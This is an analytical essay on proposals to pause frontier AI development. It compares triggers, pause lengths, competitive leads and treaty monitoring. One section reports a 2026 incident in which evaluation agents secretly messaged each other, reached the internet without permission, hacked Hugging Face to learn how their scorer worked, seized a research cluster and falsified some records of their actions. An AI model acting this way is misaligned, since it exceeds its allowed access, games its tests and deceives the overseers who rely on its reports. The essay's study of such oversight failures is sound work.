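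A commenter on AI 2040 proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that make advanced chips. The commenter estimated that anyone who wanted to race again would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would leave time to negotiate another halt. One AI 2040 author called this plausibly as good as their own plan or better. Of these ideas, it is the most convincing answer to a halt breaking down, and probably the hardest to get any government to accept.

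### Secret projects and better algorithms

In one branch of AI 2040, a covert Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. All companies together had about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them for research. The secret project has about a 200th of the computing power openly used for research then, and one reader of the branch worked out that the project reaches superintelligence around 2044. AI Futures Project puts the chance of such a project staying hidden and moving fast enough to win at less than 10 percent. Another reader objected that China might cheat anyway, because slowing America down would be worth something even if the project failed.

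MIRI would monitor people as well as chips. Its draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they worked and offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours.

However, an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Each would still have spies, and would draw conclusions if the other refused an inspection. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of leaving the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

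Better algorithms would make both kinds of monitoring harder. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. If a dangerous training run takes 100,000 H100s today, it would take about 15 after eight years of that trend (100,000 ÷ 3⁸), just under the number anyone could own without monitoring. After ten years, it would take two. The trend probably won't hold that neatly, but it explains why MIRI thinks a halt lasting decades has to cover research too. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about as much computing power at once as two average years of progress.

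AI 2040 relies on publication to slow algorithmic progress, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals get for free. Some readers thought publication would have the opposite effect, because the field has always advanced through open research. A commenter reports that Romeo Dean, a co-author, has since said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and gave the example of a small American agency trying to judge an Indian company's vaguely described training data while politicians argued about something else. Governments are much better at counting chips, because chips are physical objects.

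Yudkowsky and Soares expect less cheating than their critics do. A leader who thinks AI has a 95 percent chance of bringing great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might gamble, but they think the real odds are so bad that any leader who understood them would want to help enforce the ban. This is probably true of leaders who accept the book's conclusion, but a treaty has to survive changes of government, and a single government that doesn't accept the conclusion could break it.

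### A halt that never ends

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the permanent ban that Bostrom fears could come about without anyone choosing it. Member states would review the treaty every three years, but the executive council could amend it only by consensus. Scher and colleagues want the consensus rule because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to weaken them. But the rule would also let either the United States or China keep the halt in place because it expected to do badly in whatever came next. The suggested requirement for expert consensus could also prolong the halt, since a few respected dissenters might be enough to prevent that consensus.

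One AI 2040 author imagined something similar happening after the chip industry is destroyed. By 2040, people have learned to live without computers, and talks on how to restart AI safely and fairly continue without agreement. Meanwhile, a secret project is a few years from automating AI research. If nobody can agree on how to end a halt, it may therefore end only when someone cheats.

Still, AI 2040's main concern is that a full shutdown would collapse too soon. While the chips exist, that seems more likely than the shutdown becoming permanent, because so many companies and governments would profit from starting again. Destroying the chips would make a collapse less likely but a permanent shutdown more likely.

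If a halt became permanent, much more would be lost under MIRI's plan than under AI 2040. A world stuck at AI 2040's pause would have AIs as good as the best human experts, while one stuck under MIRI's treaty would have roughly the models it started with. Both would also need permanent monitoring. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that AI 2040 would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. AI 2040 argues that the alternatives, apart from a full shutdown, would be worse. Scher and colleagues likewise consider it worse to have a race that could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

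Some people welcome a very long wait. One commenter thought the world would probably handle AI better in a hundred years, if it became more peaceful and democratic by as much as Europe has since 1926. Others hoped to use the time to make people more intelligent. One author wasn't persuaded that this would help, since many of the people now racing to build AI are already very intelligent.

### What people would miss in the meantime

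Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt they propose would give up useful AI. If superintelligence could have cured most diseases, many people would die waiting for it, and Bostrom's model measures this loss. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology. They would also keep current models in use, and Kokotajlo thinks that over 20 years even those would change the world about as much as the internet did.

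AI 2040 gives up much less, if its forecasts are right. In its scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the government shares out the gains as a dividend. Alexander says that anyone hoping to cure cancer by 2050 would get the cure by 2035. Mowshowitz thinks these forecasts are too optimistic but not crazy, and that the case for the plan holds even if growth is much slower. He is right, but slower growth would make it harder to persuade voters to wait, and people who expected less from AI in the first place would see less reason for the monitoring.

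Many critics don't expect superintelligence soon, so they think either proposal would sacrifice a great deal for no benefit. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin says he doesn't know whether superintelligence is coming soon. He suggests that both sides agree now on a list of events, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent, that would make everyone much more open to a slowdown. Both sides could accept the list because each expects its own forecast to prove correct. Mowshowitz likes the idea but can't see who would make such an agreement or keep it, since developers have already rushed past many things that people once called obvious red lines.

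## How the proposals differ on the trigger

Two of the proposals need no trigger, because their supporters want the pause to begin immediately. The others would start it in response to an accident, a missing safeguard or a new level of capability.

| Proposal | What starts the pause | What stops | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Nothing further; start now | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse |
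| OpenAI's pauses of 2026 | An escape, or signs of critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning and some running of the newest models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 2026 delay | Alignment and security below a new internal standard | The next pre-training run | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Warning signs of a dangerous capability before the safeguards exist | Training or deployment | Anthropic |
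| Anthropic's policy of July 2026 | Automated AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are all safe | Development and deployment | Anthropic |
| Bostrom | AGI exists | Full deployment | The developer |
| Greenblatt and Larsen | AI capable enough to take over safety research | Gains in general capability | The company |
| Amodei's waiting period | A finished model that is significantly more capable | Using that model to build later ones | The company, with evaluators inside it |
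| Pachocki's standards | Evidence of safety that falls short of a shared standard | Further scaling | Auditors, agencies or international bodies |
| AI 2040 | AI as good as the best human experts | Increases in the capability limit | The US and Chinese governments |
| MIRI's treaty | Nothing further; start now | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The governments that sign |

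In most of these proposals, the company that would have to stop also decides whether it must.

A trigger also achieves little if it stops too narrow an activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what happened after the company restricted its Astra model to more secure environments on August 7. Over the next week, researchers used 59 percent less computing power on models of Astra's class. But they used 17 percent more on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, so reinforcement learning as a whole hardly slowed.

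### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real case for testing these triggers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. By late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI went back to testing its models' hacking skills. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

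On July 8, agents taking a very hard hacking test set up a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on July 16. By July 19 the agents had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm that day, and on July 20, nearly ten weeks after the first note, the company realised that its agents were responsible.

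Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for another way to pass. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task but joined anyway. According to OpenAI, the attack didn't improve their scores because the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

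The investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13, leaving out the earlier signs in training and the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster. The investigators also lacked a small part of the agents' messages and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI had built the main model behind the attack for internal research and never planned to release it, so a pause tied to its release would never have begun. A trigger before internal use is better, but these agents were taking part in an evaluation, which is how a company finds out whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. Any trigger based on measured capability requires some testing of this kind, and a company needs strong containment to do that testing safely.

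Several other triggers in the table would probably have missed the attack too. The agents seem to have been well short of both AGI and the ability to take over safety research. Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to build later ones, though his separate requirement to assess a model's risks before training might have helped.

Monitoring the training might have helped more. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common as the run went on. A company that saw this could pause partway through training, before it had a finished model to test. But OpenAI found the pattern with monitors it had improved with hindsight, and might not have seen it so clearly in June.

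OpenAI stopped because of the accident and the signs about Astra. The company calls the attack a "warning shot." Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) but thinks it might be the last one. Waiting for an accident works only if small accidents come before large ones and people notice the small ones. The agents in July were already researching how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents that were better at falsifying records might give no warning before a large accident.

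### What a company gains by waiting

The attack also supports the main argument for a late trigger, that researchers learn a lot from real, capable systems. OpenAI now believes that agents it had trained to work together on some tasks carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Researchers could hardly have learned this by studying GPT-4 in 2023. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress after AGI for the same reason.

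By that stage, AI can also do some of the safety work. METR's investigation is a small example, in which three people used AI agents to analyse more than a thousand extremely long transcripts in under a month, though they couldn't fully trust the results.

The remaining argument is that a long pause now would leave a company with no lead to use at a later danger point. This assumes that a company can save its lead, which is doubtful. Bostrom wrote in early 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead. A company that saves its lead for later may still lose it if a competitor overtakes it or someone steals its work.

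### What can go wrong before a late trigger

A late trigger makes sense only if AI becomes very useful for safety research before it becomes very dangerous. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By July, OpenAI's agents were able to break into another company. But according to OpenAI, in the months before September people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents completed successfully. So AI could do serious hacking before it could reliably do a day's research by itself. However, the attack was far from a catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents were already useful assistants.

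A company also has to prepare long before a late trigger. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They want developers to be able to detect AI agents misusing computing power by the time AI automates most internal research, which they define as the point where giving up AI agents would reduce a lab's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. They also want security that can stop very well-resourced attackers by the time AI can rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels. They present these thresholds as a way to agree on goals, and explicitly not as triggers for action. A company could sensibly set early deadlines for its safeguards and a later trigger for its pause.

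Even a well-prepared company might not stop when the time came. A late trigger would take a model that can do AI research out of use just when it is worth most to its owner. A researcher who used to work at a leading company guessed that $100,000 of computing power might then do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Anthropic's record is also discouraging. Before reaching the threshold, it dropped a promise to pause that had sounded unconditional, and when it announced in November that it had reached the threshold, no pause followed automatically.

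By Greenblatt and Larsen's rough figures, a pause that begins once AI speeds up AI research fifteenfold produces about 2.5 times as much safety work as an equally long pause at the end of their preparation phase. The later pause therefore loses its advantage if the company is less than 40 percent as likely to go through with it. For example, if there is a 50 percent chance that the company would pause at the earlier point, the chance that it would pause at the later one has to be at least 20 percent. This comparison counts only the amount of safety work, and any danger on the way to the later trigger would raise the required chance.

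### Overhang and false alarms

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many could happen no matter when the pause begins, such as work moving to less careful developers or rules adding paperwork without reducing the danger, but two relate more directly to the trigger.

One risk of pausing is overhang, a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. If everyone stops training frontier models for two years, but better chips and methods keep raising effective compute ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the first training run afterwards could use 81 times as much effective compute as the last one before the pause. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests at every fourfold increase, so a developer that made the jump all at once would skip the tests at 4, 16 and 64 times. Bostrom adds that society would miss the chance to get used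 to the weaker systems in between. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody can control them any more.

Overhang is a stronger argument against long pauses that end suddenly than against early pauses, though it is often used against early ones. A two-year pause leaves the same 81-fold jump whether it starts from a weak model or a strong one, and the jump from the strong model is probably more dangerous. Overhang is worse for early pauses mainly because they have to last longer to cover the dangerous period. It is a smaller problem when only the leader pauses, because rivals keep training and the world still sees the intermediate models.

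Pausing too early could also damage the credibility of later calls to pause. Bostrom fears that people will decide the early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. He thinks unheeded warnings can do similar damage if no catastrophe follows. The 2023 letter is the nearest thing to a test of this. No company stopped and no disaster came within the six months, yet three years later more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for help in preparing a slowdown. The letter can't have ruined the idea, although the attack on Hugging Face a week before the employees' statement may have repaired some damage. If companies had carried out a pause for nothing, the damage might have been more lasting.

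A late pause could also look unnecessary, because if it prevents a catastrophe, the public will see only that nothing happened. But the company would at least have a dangerous model to show people, so the credibility argument is a fairly good reason to wait for visible evidence, though not necessarily until AGI.

### Research behind closed doors

A government or outside evaluator can't act on a trigger that it can't observe. Public releases give outsiders regular chances to test new models, but a company can automate its research without releasing anything. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world.

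For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Their most common reasons were that a release would help competitors and that a company could make better use of scarce computing power itself. Those who disagreed mostly cited companies' need for money. One startup founder thought that companies needing to raise $20 billion a year couldn't afford to hold models back. The sample wasn't random, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the proportions matter less than the reasons.

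When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British government institutes that test AI assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models used internally. Outside evaluators have since gained much better access to some companies, but only by invitation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the investigators see confidential evidence and state their main conclusions freely. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for a late trigger.

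Toner and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice and California's transparency law did little to reveal how far companies had automated their research. Some participants in their workshop worried that strict disclosure rules could lead company lawyers to restrict what staff now tell officials informally.

### Can anyone detect automated AI research in time?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held the workshop in July 2025 and published its findings the following January. The participants broadly agreed that runaway improvement was possible and that preparation should begin, but not on how likely it was. Toner and colleagues set out four ways in which automation could proceed:

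- AI does more and more of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and progress explodes.
- AI does more and more of the research, but further gains become too hard to find and capabilities level off.
- AI automates some parts, such as coding, while other parts remain slow and hold everything back.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they stay central even if progress is fast.

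These scenarios would look much the same in their early stages, with AI taking on a growing share of the work. Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data will settle the dispute. Someone who expects an explosion can treat each remaining weakness as a problem that better software will soon fix, while a sceptic can reply that companies have automated only the easy tasks.

They still recommend collecting the data, and sort the possible indicators into three kinds:

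| Kind of evidence | Examples | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Finishing long or messy tasks, learning on the job | May give early warning | Doesn't measure automation itself |
| Tests of research skills | Coding, running experiments, coming up with ideas | Early and repeatable | Differs from real research |
| Signs inside companies | Spending, hiring, the size of tasks staff give to AI | Shows actual use | Often late and secret |

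By late 2026, there was more of this evidence, and it was mixed. On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

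Hours of agent work are easy to count, but they don't translate directly into progress. OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but they also had much more computing power than before. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. In November it published a second study, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which adds a measure of model capability and describes the agents' performance as still uneven.

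AI models did much worse on tests of original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human researchers' improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This study begins to fill the gap in tests that Toner and colleagues had noted. It compared the models' work with only one human technique, so the exact figure may not mean much, but the result is good evidence that AI couldn't yet do the whole job.

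Progress at Anthropic had nevertheless sped up a lot. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But its estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, and Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so even investigators with access to the company's private evidence couldn't tell from this measurement whether Anthropic had crossed it.

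These findings can all be true. AI may greatly speed up a research programme by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas, so a trigger based on AI fully replacing researchers could come long after research has become dangerously fast. A trigger based on speed would come sooner, but it depends on a measurement with a very wide margin of error. One of the people Field and colleagues interviewed saw this as a general problem with red lines: the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger. OpenAI's definition of an intern is concrete enough to check, but meeting it is weak evidence about whether progress is about to accelerate out of control.

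Anthropic's judgements over the year show how gradually a company can approach such a threshold. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each much more capable model, so that less would depend on the threshold. Later, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers. It also found that Claude Fable 5.1's effect on the speed of research was in line with existing trends.

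In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in that assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. On November 10, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold.

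People noticed the change only at about the time it happened. If the naive extrapolation in Cotra's essay is right, superintelligence could follow within a year, which would leave little time to arrange a pause that nobody had prepared. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer*, published on November 30, that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure AI's capabilities and test safeguards against them.

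A company could pause when it can no longer rule out that it has crossed a threshold, instead of waiting until it is sure. For Anthropic, that might have meant stopping around February instead of November. The comparison is loose, because the February threshold concerned AI that could do the work of entry-level researchers and the November one concerned the speed of progress. But nine months is longer than the usual lead between American companies. The date of a pause may therefore depend more on whether the company has to prove that its AI is below the threshold, or someone else has to prove that it is above, than on how the threshold is worded.

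## How the proposals differ on length

Companies have paused for as little as 11 days, and MIRI wants a halt with no end date. Some pauses last a fixed time, while the length of others depends on the size of the developer's lead over its competitors, a safety condition or an agreement between governments.

| Pause | Length | What sets the length | Who could extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stops of 2026 | Two weeks, then 11 days | Safety condition: repaired containment | OpenAI |
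| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days for each frontier model | Calendar | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delayed pre-training run | At least six weeks | Calendar, plus an internal standard | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days for each model | Calendar | A qualified agency |
| Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months | Lead | The company, until a rival catches up |
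| 2023 open letter | At least six months | Calendar | The labs, or governments |
| Bostrom | Some months to a few years | Safety condition: risk no longer falling fast | The developer |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | One to three years | Lead over foreign developers | The US government |
| AI 2040 | About ten years | Agreement | The US and Chinese governments |
| Anthropic's policy of 2023 | No limit | Safety condition: safeguards in place | Anthropic |
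| Pachocki's standards | No limit | Safety condition: evidence that meets a shared standard | Auditors, agencies or international bodies |
| MIRI's treaty | No end date, perhaps decades | Agreement, with safety conditions for ending it | Nobody needs to; it runs until governments end it |

These lengths aren't directly comparable because the pauses stop different things. In the earlier worked example, a 60-day wait under Amodei's rule delayed the next model by only 20 days, so a full stop of three weeks would have delayed it slightly more than the 60-day wait did.

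A developer that pauses alone and wants to stay ahead also has to keep the pause shorter than its lead over competitors, even if it would prefer a longer one.

### How large the leads are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of that week. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point gain is a little over four months of progress.

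Anthropic's public lead lasted about eight days, however, not four months. By November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as topping the index. Converting points into months shows how long the field usually takes to improve by that much, but OpenAI had evidently done most of the work before Anthropic's record became public.

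Rivals took longer earlier in the year. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, no other company's model on Epoch's list scored higher until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 9, about three months later. Fable 5 also passed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been out for less than seven weeks.

Even the order of the companies is uncertain, because they use models before releasing them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) says that Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its launch. The post estimates a score of about 161 for Mythos Preview, compared with Epoch's 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro. If the February version was already that good, OpenAI was behind when it released GPT-5.4 Pro, the model that seemed to put it three months ahead. But OpenAI may also have had a better unreleased model.

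The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90 percent range for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a spread equal to more than five months of progress, though some of the error probably cancels out when comparing two models that took the same tests. Which model leads can also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering. A company worried about automated AI research should probably give the software score more weight.

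Estimates of the American lead over China vary even more, partly because people measure two different gaps. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American models. The forward-looking gap is the one that limits how long a pause can last, but estimating it requires a forecast.

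| What the estimate compares | Gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, average from 2023 to late 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| The best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, and the American frontier, looking backward (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| The same model on an index weighted towards everyday usefulness (scaling01) | About 1.5 months |
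| Chinese developers and Mythos Preview, looking forward from its launch (scaling01) | About 8.6 to 11 months |

A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch also gives the average gap between open and closed models as four months, but it gives the gap as 8 points too, which would be almost seven months at 14 points a year. The choice of method can therefore change the estimate by almost three months.

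The forward-looking estimate is roughly twice the backward-looking one for Kimi K3. It may be somewhat too long, because scaling01 used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points below the one Epoch now lists.

The gap also depends on which ability is measured. The British and American government institutes that test AI assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A country that paused because of AI's hacking abilities might therefore be able to pause for longer than the general indexes suggest.

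All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models because they were unsure whether they could legally release them. scaling01 also thought that these companies' more thorough safety testing might hide another month of lead. Chinese companies could have unreleased models too. A leading developer knows about its own unreleased models but has to guess about everyone else's, so it should treat any estimate of its lead as uncertain by months.

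### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose a company is six months ahead and keeps one month in reserve for after the pause, so it can pause for five months. If AI makes safety work 1.5 times as fast as it is today, the company gets 7.5 months' worth of present-day safety work out of the pause. If AI makes it three times as fast, the company gets 15 months' worth.

The threefold speedup in safety research requires powerful AI. Under Greenblatt and Larsen's rough formula, AI would first have to speed up the labour in AI research about sixfold. A rival only a few months behind might soon have similar AI. A lead of six months at the rival's old speed would then run out sooner, just as the pause was becoming most productive.

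The company could instead divide its lead into a series of waits, one before it uses each new model for research. If its rivals never wait and the company makes no progress while it waits, a six-month lead allows three waits of 60 days or two of 90. If the company continues its research with the older model during each wait, and each new model speeds up research by half, as in the earlier example, a 60-day wait shortens the lead by only 20 days. The same lead then allows nine such waits.

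With a lead of eight days, however, the company would lose its lead if it waited 60 days even once. A 14-day wait would shorten the lead by about five days. Anthropic's 14 days therefore look very cautious for a company six months ahead, but not for one eight days ahead and determined to stay ahead.

### When rivals copy the work

A rival can skip some of its own research by using a stronger model to grade its model's answers, or by training its model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced such campaigns to Chinese companies. Nobody outside those companies knows how much they gained.

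Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the usefulness index since about autumn 2025. Copying would help explain this, but there are other explanations. Followers can see which directions have already worked, and companies can train hard on the kinds of tasks that a well-known index includes.

If copying makes the rival 1.5 times as fast, it needs only four months to cover what would have taken six. With the one-month reserve, the pause shrinks from five months to three:

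| Lead | Pause | Safety work at 1.5 times today's speed | Safety work at three times today's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 months | 1 month | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | None | None | None |

Because the reserve stays the same, the pause shrinks by a larger proportion than the lead. A company whose lead falls from six months to two loses four fifths of its safety work.

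Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief can run the model as soon as it has enough chips, and the lead may disappear within days. A pause also gives thieves more time to try to steal the same model. However, copying or stealing a model only lets a rival catch up to that model. To get ahead during the pause, the rival has to improve the model, although having a stolen one could help with that.

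A company planning a long pause therefore has good reason to secure its weights first. Keeping four months of lead is worth as much as gaining four months, and it doesn't require making any model more capable.

### The case for a year or two

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument for the United States as a whole in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. He expected the US government to become closely involved in building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, and thought the most dangerous period would begin when AI automated AI research. If the country was only a month or two ahead of China at that point, it would have to race ahead with no margin for safety. If it was one or two years ahead, it could use part of its lead to work on alignment and still finish first. He wanted American labs to protect their secrets immediately, because he thought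 they were already inventing the methods that would decide the size of the lead.

The public figures for 2026 showed no such lead. Epoch's largest gap since 2023 was 14 months, but its average was seven, and the central forecasts from July 2026 were all under a year. The true gap might have been larger because of work that companies kept secret, but nobody planning a pause could count on that.

Aschenbrenner's argument explains why someone worried about AI might still want their own country to move fast. Its weak point is the assumption that a government with a lead would give some of it up to slow down. A government that values its lead for its own sake may never do so. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he said the United States was leading "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way."

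Amodei also hopes for an extra year or two, but he bases his case on how much researchers can learn from current models. He thinks coordination would let companies slow down without losing their commercial positions or America's lead, and he doesn't expect the extra time to come from one company's lead.

Coordination between American companies could achieve the first of these, but the second is harder. A one-year delay is longer than America's average lead over China, and a two-year delay is longer than its largest lead. Chip controls might extend the lead, and Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy, but a two-year delay would probably require China to slow down too.

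Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. Amodei makes the more modest claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Both could be right. Suppose two years of work lowered the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 8. That would be a great reduction and well worth having, but almost nobody would accept an 8 percent risk of catastrophe from a power station. The disagreement over length is therefore partly about how much risk people should accept when they resume development.

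### What each length leaves time for

In a few days or weeks, engineers can test a model and repair faults they already understand, but they may not have time to find out everything that went wrong. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on August 26, 2026, after OpenAI's two-week stop had ended.

Two or three months give unknown faults a chance to appear, especially if many people are using the model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's waiting period but would also require a company to make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel, a podcaster, thinks this would help people improve alignment step by step, presumably because many users would find failures that a company's own testers miss.

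Patel's rule would also make leads easier to estimate by narrowing the gap between secret and public models. But rivals could begin copying each model's outputs sooner. A company also couldn't use a model to build its successor if the model was too dangerous to release, though many people would consider that an advantage.

In about six months, a company can find a fault, change the training, and check whether the fault is gone or just harder to see. It may be able to do this several times. Slow studies, such as the large trials on biological weapons that Karnofsky found always came too late, also become useful, because if development stopped for the length of a trial, the results would still apply to the best model.

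New kinds of safeguards and new theory take longer. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices would take more than two years. A company that starts this work when a pause begins is unlikely to finish it within any pause its lead allows. AI could speed up some of the work, but people would still need time to check the results, install equipment and learn to use it.

The proposals that depend on solving alignment, such as MIRI's, leave the length of the pause open or give a very rough guess, because nobody can say how long a scientific problem will take to solve when they don't know what the solution looks like.

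### Ending on a date or on evidence

With a fixed end date, everyone knows when the pause will end, outsiders can easily see whether a company restarted early, and nobody can shorten the pause by writing a persuasive report. Investors and rivals may also accept the pause more readily if they know how long it can last. But it ends even if researchers have learned nothing. A company that does excellent safety work also has to wait just as long as one that does none, so companies may prefer to spend the time preparing for their next training runs.

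If a pause ends on evidence, good safety work can shorten it. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how several developers could do this together:

1. Developers have their most advanced models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn about the failure and pause related work.
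4. They analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Because rivals stop too, the pause can last longer than any one company's lead. It could last a week if the precautions were simple, or years if nobody knew how to meet the threshold. Each further failure would start a new pause, so the total time paused could be long even if each pause was short.

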